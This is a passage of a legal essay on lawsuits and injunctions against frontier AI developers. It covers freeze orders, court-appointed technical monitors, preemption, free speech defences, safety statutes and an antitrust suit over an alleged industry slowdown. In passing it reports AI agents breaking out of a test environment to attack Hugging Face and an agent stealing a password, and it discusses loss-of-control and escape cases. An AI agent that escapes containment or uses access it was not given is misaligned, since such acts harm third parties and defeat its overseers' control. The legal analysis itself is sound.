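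An order that limits each company to the level of its own best model would also let the leader keep its lead. A company in fifth place would violate the order by catching up, even though its new model would be no more dangerous than one already on sale. A single ceiling for all companies would be fairer. The judge would also have to decide whether "current" models include those a company uses internally but hasn't released. If they do, the order might allow a company to release a model more dangerous than any the public has seen.

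### Who would check?

Experts can help a judge supervise a technical order. In 2002, a court approved a judgment settling the federal government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The judgment, which lasted until 2011, created a committee of three technical experts who could inspect the company's source code. A judge could appoint similar monitors for an AI developer and give them access to its computing records and test results. Large training runs would be hard to hide from them, because these runs keep thousands of chips busy for weeks or months.

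The companies would struggle to argue that outside review is impossible. In late September, several of their leaders joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord under which companies would use external evaluators and auditors, according to Athrappully. The companies might cite the accord as a reason for the judge not to issue an injunction. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalty for breaking it, while a court can fine a company for contempt if it violates an injunction.

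The monitors would find it much easier to confirm that a company had stopped than to confirm that it could safely restart. The experts in the Microsoft case could compare software with written requirements, but experts disagree about what would prove that a highly capable model is under control. Two qualified reviewers might therefore give a judge opposite conclusions. The judge could handle that disagreement by putting the burden of proof on the developer, which is roughly the standard Altman described to the Security Council.

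### Rivals and lost benefits

OpenAI's complaint that it is being singled out matters more here than in a suit about past break-ins, because if a court freezes one company, its customers may just move to competitors. In the earlier illustration, when one company cancels a training run, rivals recreate 90% of the danger, and each person's risk of death falls by only 0.021%. That reduction is still worth about $17 trillion on the sliding scale, far more than a run costs. But a judge may be reluctant to seriously harm one company for a reduction in risk that nobody can observe.

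The nonprofits partly answer this objection by suing five companies at once. The order they seek wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories or American companies they haven't sued, but it could help developers that say they want to slow down but can't do so alone. Customers have brought a proposed class action accusing leading AI companies of breaking antitrust law by collaborating, and a federal judge refused in November to separate SpaceX's AI business from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News describes a suit that alleges an illegal agreement to slow AI development. If five companies stop because a judge orders them to, they haven't agreed with each other to stop. A settlement that all five negotiated together might raise the antitrust question again.

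The companies will also argue that an order would deprive people of AI's benefits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August that AI would bring greater "prosperity, health, and freedom", and objected to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". His objection about power has some force against a freeze that would keep today's leading companies ahead. The argument about lost benefits is weaker than it sounds, because the nonprofits aren't asking the judge to shut down existing models. Doctors and scientists could keep using those models and would lose only what better ones would have added.

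That loss could still be large. On the generous assumption used earlier, that new models would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a six-month freeze would need to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2,700 to save as many lives as the delay would lose. The reduction might be much bigger if researchers used the time to find better ways of controlling models. If the companies waited for the order to expire and then started the same training runs, the freeze would only have postponed the danger.

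## What could block these claims even if their elements were met?

Even if a judge found that a frontier developer had created a public nuisance, the judge might still have to dismiss the case. The developer could argue that the political branches should decide the matter, that federal law preempts the state's claim, or that the First Amendment protects its work. Against a criminal charge, it could also argue that it had no fair notice that an old statute covered AI.

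### Political questions

Federal courts refuse to decide "political questions". Under *Baker v. Carr* (1962), these are mainly issues that the Constitution gives to Congress or the president, or that judges have no workable standard for deciding.

OpenAI relied on this doctrine against Tamlyn Hunt, the lawyer who wanted its products kept out of Hawaii. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes the company's argument that his grievances were "policy issues" that a court could resolve only by "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests". Hunt wrote in Scientific American that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to "this president or this Congress", which explains why he sued but doesn't answer the legal argument. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii did not decide whether the doctrine applied, because Hunt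 lacked standing and a rewritten complaint might remove the problem.

In a footnote, the judge cited *Corrie v. Caterpillar*, a 2007 appeal over the death of Rachel Corrie, an American activist crushed by an Israeli army bulldozer in Gaza. Her family sued Caterpillar, which made the bulldozer. The appeal judges dismissed the case because the American government had paid for the bulldozers, so a verdict against Caterpillar would have condemned American foreign policy. That reasoning would not apply to a private training run unless the government had ordered or paid for it.

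Climate cases are a closer comparison, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can decide them. In September 2009 a federal judge in California dismissed an Alaskan village's nuisance claim against energy companies, partly because she would have had to decide how much greenhouse gas was acceptable. Earlier that month, a federal appeals court in New York had let several states bring a similar claim against power companies, reasoning that judges had long decided pollution disputes. The Supreme Court ended the New York case in 2011 on another ground.

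A judge doesn't need to make AI policy to decide whether OpenAI should have sealed its test environment before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The defence that courts shouldn't make policy is much stronger against a request to freeze the whole industry, since the judge would have to decide what chance of extinction is acceptable and weigh it against medicine, jobs and competition with China.

The federal doctrine doesn't bind state courts, where all the pending requests for limits on new models are, but those courts have their own versions. In 2001 a California appeal court refused to decide whether an insurer's way of paying for hospital care was unfair under the state's unfair competition law, because deciding would have meant setting economic policy for health care. AI companies will probably cite that decision against the nonprofits that want a freeze. The nonprofits can reply that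 California regulates health insurers but has no agency that decides whether a developer may build a model, so only a court could rule on their complaint.

### Can Washington override the states?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can order it in a statute, or a state rule can give way because it conflicts with a federal one. Federal agencies can also preempt state law, but only with power that Congress has given them.

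President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado rewrote its act before any court had ruled on suits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

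The privacy group EPIC says that neither the president nor the commission can override state law this way. It is right about the president, who can have lawyers challenge a state's statute in court but can't repeal it. The commission has some power to make binding rules, but a policy statement is not a binding rule.

The order also targets laws about AI, whereas negligence and public nuisance apply to everybody. Hawaii's climate suit against oil companies relied on general law too, and when the federal government sued to stop it, a judge dismissed the federal case for lack of standing.

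Congress has so far not overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Hunt told the Hawaii court that this vote had preserved the states' authority and defeated OpenAI's constitutional defence (MLex, *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI*, 2025). He overstated the vote's effect, because courts infer little from failed proposals. But he didn't need the inference, since state law stands until a federal law displaces it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026.

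OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court because one of the state's consumer protection claims alleges that OpenAI broke the federal children's privacy law. Florida replied that its complaint also covered safety warnings, product testing and reliability, which have nothing to do with children's privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

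Judge Cannon held that she had no jurisdiction over Florida's suit against OpenAI and that "complete preemption" did not apply, and she sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Under this rare doctrine, a federal statute so dominates a subject that any claim about it counts as federal. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence in state court, but a children's privacy law has little bearing on whether the company may train a new model.

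Anthropic lost a similar argument when Reddit sued it for taking users' posts. A federal judge held that the Copyright Act did not preempt Reddit's claims, including unfair competition, and returned them to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims*.

The bill most likely to change this is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would leave generally applicable law in place, so nuisance and negligence claims should survive. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since proposed a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her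 version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Democrats won both houses in November, which improves that version's chances.

An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In June, 203 state legislators warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

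Federal law can block a tort claim even when the statute promises to leave ordinary tort law alone. Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda that had no driver's airbag, and she sued for negligent design. The federal car safety statute said that obeying its standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. But federal officials had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags and other restraints, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that her claim was barred because it conflicted with that policy. If a federal agency approved a particular way of containing AI models, a developer could use *Geier* to argue that a state jury cannot find that method negligent.

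### Words, training and containment

The First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as people's, and it has already helped OpenAI defeat a defamation suit. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and a Georgia judge ruled against him in May 2025. According to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, the judge agreed that Walters had not proved the degree of fault the Constitution requires. She accepted that OpenAI was not even negligent, because it led the industry in reducing such errors and warned users about them.

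Other judges have been less willing to treat a chatbot as a speaker. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. No court has yet ruled on OpenAI's argument that the First Amendment protects the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations.

Even if a model's output is speech, the First Amendment does not protect all of it. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A developer that tries to block weapons recipes would make no such concession, so it might have a real First Amendment defence if its model helped a terrorist.

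In a loss-of-control case, the First Amendment would not protect an agent's theft of a password any more than it would protect a burglary. A state can also regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to ideas, even if the rule incidentally limits speech. For example, a newspaper must obey the fire code in its printing plant, and an order to disconnect dangerous tests from the internet is similar.

A ban on building more capable models would raise a harder free speech question. The developer would argue that training a model creates information, which the Supreme Court has treated as speech, and that limiting a model's capability limits the information it can contain. The state would answer that it is restricting what the model can do. A court that accepted the developer's argument would probably require proof that nothing less than a ban would work, which would favour narrower orders for monitoring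 and containment.

In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against publishing it online because the order targeted what the program did. A state could cite that decision against a developer that wanted to publish a dangerous model's weights.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a forum is usually not liable for a user's libel. But it does not protect a company for information the company helps create, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch made that point during a 2023 hearing, though the case was not about AI.

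Section 230 is even less useful as a defence against a claim about an AI system's training or escape, because nobody else's information is involved. In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a feature that displayed how fast a user was moving. Their sons had died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour, and the parents said the feature encouraged such driving. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were complaining about Snap's own design. Section 230 also has no effect on federal criminal law.

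### Fair notice

The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair warning of what it forbids. Both legislators and judges can break this rule. In 1960 two Black students sat down in a South Carolina drugstore restaurant and refused to leave. The state's trespass law covered people who entered after being told not to, but the state's highest court stretched it to cover people who stayed after being told to leave. The Supreme Court reversed the students' convictions in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) because nothing had warned them that the law would be read that way.

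A developer could argue that the law didn't give fair warning that its conduct was criminal. No reported case has applied the fair-warning rule to an AI developer, since nobody has prosecuted one for endangering the public. The defence would be strongest in Pennsylvania against the charge of risking a catastrophe, because no court seems to have decided whether software is a "dangerous means". It would be weaker against reckless endangerment, which isn't limited to particular means. The Supreme Court said in 1997 that prosecutors don't need an earlier case with nearly identical facts, as long as the law was reasonably clear. A general statute isn't unclear just because legislators hadn't heard of the danger when they passed it. For example, a law against endangering people could cover someone who did so with a drone, even if it was passed before drones existed.

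Proof of recklessness also weakens the defence that the law gave no fair warning. A chief executive who knew that a model might kill people could claim only ignorance of the law. Her better argument is that she didn't know what level of risk was criminal, when governments were encouraging the work and buying the product. A district attorney could give companies more warning by announcing which test results would lead to charges if they carried on. The announcement couldn't extend the statute, but it would make a claim of no warning harder to sustain.

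Fair notice matters less in civil cases. The lead paint companies argued that California had unfairly punished them for sales that were lawful when made decades earlier, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. Fair notice is even less of an obstacle to an injunction, which governs only what the company does after the judge has told it the rule.

### Does obeying a safety law protect a developer?

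California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, impose similar duties, and Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028. A developer that complied with these laws would want a court to treat its compliance as a complete defense.

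Complying with a safety statute usually doesn't block a negligence claim. Courts treat the statute as a minimum, so a driver who hits a cyclist in thick fog can be negligent even if she was within the speed limit. Compliance is still evidence of care, and a jury may find it persuasive. But it is weak evidence when the company wrote its own framework, since an undemanding framework is easy to follow. SB 53 also provides that its duties don't relieve anyone of duties under other laws.

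California has two rules that look more promising for developers. Under the first, section 3482 of the Civil Code, nothing done under "the express authority of a statute" can be a nuisance. Courts read that narrowly. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court let homeowners near Los Angeles airport recover for the noise, because state law authorised the city to run an airport but no statute expressly approved the noise. SB 53 only sets out what a developer that trains a model must publish and report. It doesn't authorise anyone to train a model or to let agents escape.

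The other rule bars a UCL plaintiff from attacking a practice as unfair if another statute clearly permits it. But the California Supreme Court said in 1999 that failing to forbid something is different from permitting it. The legislature has neither forbidden nor clearly permitted superintelligence. Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter safety bill, doesn't amount to permission, because a vetoed bill has no legal effect.

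These laws may help plaintiffs. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths, so a developer would struggle to argue that this danger was unforeseeable. If a company ignores its own framework, an injured plaintiff can ask the court to presume negligence, provided the violation caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. Before anyone is injured, an attorney general could base a UCL claim on the same violation. The remedy would probably be an order to follow the framework, which might still allow the training run.

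The laws also produce evidence that could help prove recklessness. An Illinois auditor's report that the company could not contain its latest model, for example, would show what the managers knew. Full compliance would help the defence more in a criminal case than in tort, since recklessness requires a gross deviation from reasonable conduct.

### Bills to shield developers

Some legislators have tried to limit developers' liability by statute. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish details of how their models work and do not act recklessly. Congress had not passed it by December 2026, and it was not written for a model that escapes.

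An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, as long as the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It did not become law, and the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

The Illinois shield would have made a merely careless developer liable for a small accident but not for a huge one. A company worth $50 billion couldn't pay for all the harm from a huge accident, but the shield would have spared it from paying victims even that $50 billion, and so removed most of its financial reason to prevent the accident. The bill's text would not obviously have stopped an attorney general from seeking an injunction beforehand, because an injunction doesn't make anyone liable for harm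 that has already happened.

The White House has proposed something similar for misuse. Its March 2026 framework for Congress recommends barring states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The first case this blocked would probably be Florida's investigation of the campus shooting. It would not protect a developer that lost control of its own agents, because no outsider would have broken the law.

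### The suit against slowing down

Some plaintiffs want the courts to stop AI companies, but others say the companies have illegally agreed to slow down. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

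Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the complaint treats Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer. Amodei called for "industry-wide coordination", and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with him within the day. The complaint also alleges that company representatives had been meeting since July. The defendants will probably argue that praising an essay is not promising to follow it. The private meetings could matter more if they produced commitments.

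The subscribers say they are paying the same price for a product that is improving more slowly. If the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, ten million subscribers would lose $240 million over a year. Antitrust law triples damages, so the companies would owe $720 million. The subscribers concede in their complaint that no effect on the products has shown up yet. Like Hunt, they are complaining partly about future harm, but antitrust law expressly allows an injunction against a threatened loss.

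A safety motive may not protect AI companies from an antitrust claim if they agree to slow development. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their professional rule against competing on price was justified because cheap engineering was dangerous. It held that the law does not allow a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow model development could count as a restriction on output. If a court saw the agreement as nothing more than that, it would be automatically illegal, whatever its purpose. The law firm thinks joint investment in safety research would look very different, provided each company set its own timetable.

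Officials have offered some reassurance, but no antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The department can also review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

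Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceX had also tried to send its part of the *Buist* case to private arbitration before the judge refused to separate its AI business from the case. Arbitration clauses could obstruct other customers' suits too, but they don't bind an attorney general or people who never signed up. In California, customers can't sign away the right to seek an injunction that protects the general public.

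A developer charged with recklessness might cite *Buist* to argue that the law forbids it to stop, but the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the order they want would ban joint limits on speed, computing power and release dates but let each company take its own precautions. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and the Constitution protects such lobbying from antitrust claims.

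The suit supports a narrower excuse. If a prosecutor asks why the leading companies didn't agree to stop together, each can answer that it might have had to pay triple damages. But a company can't claim that it faced the same risk for stopping its own next training run. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure is a commercial reason to keep going, and a jury deciding whether the risk was justified could give it very little weight.
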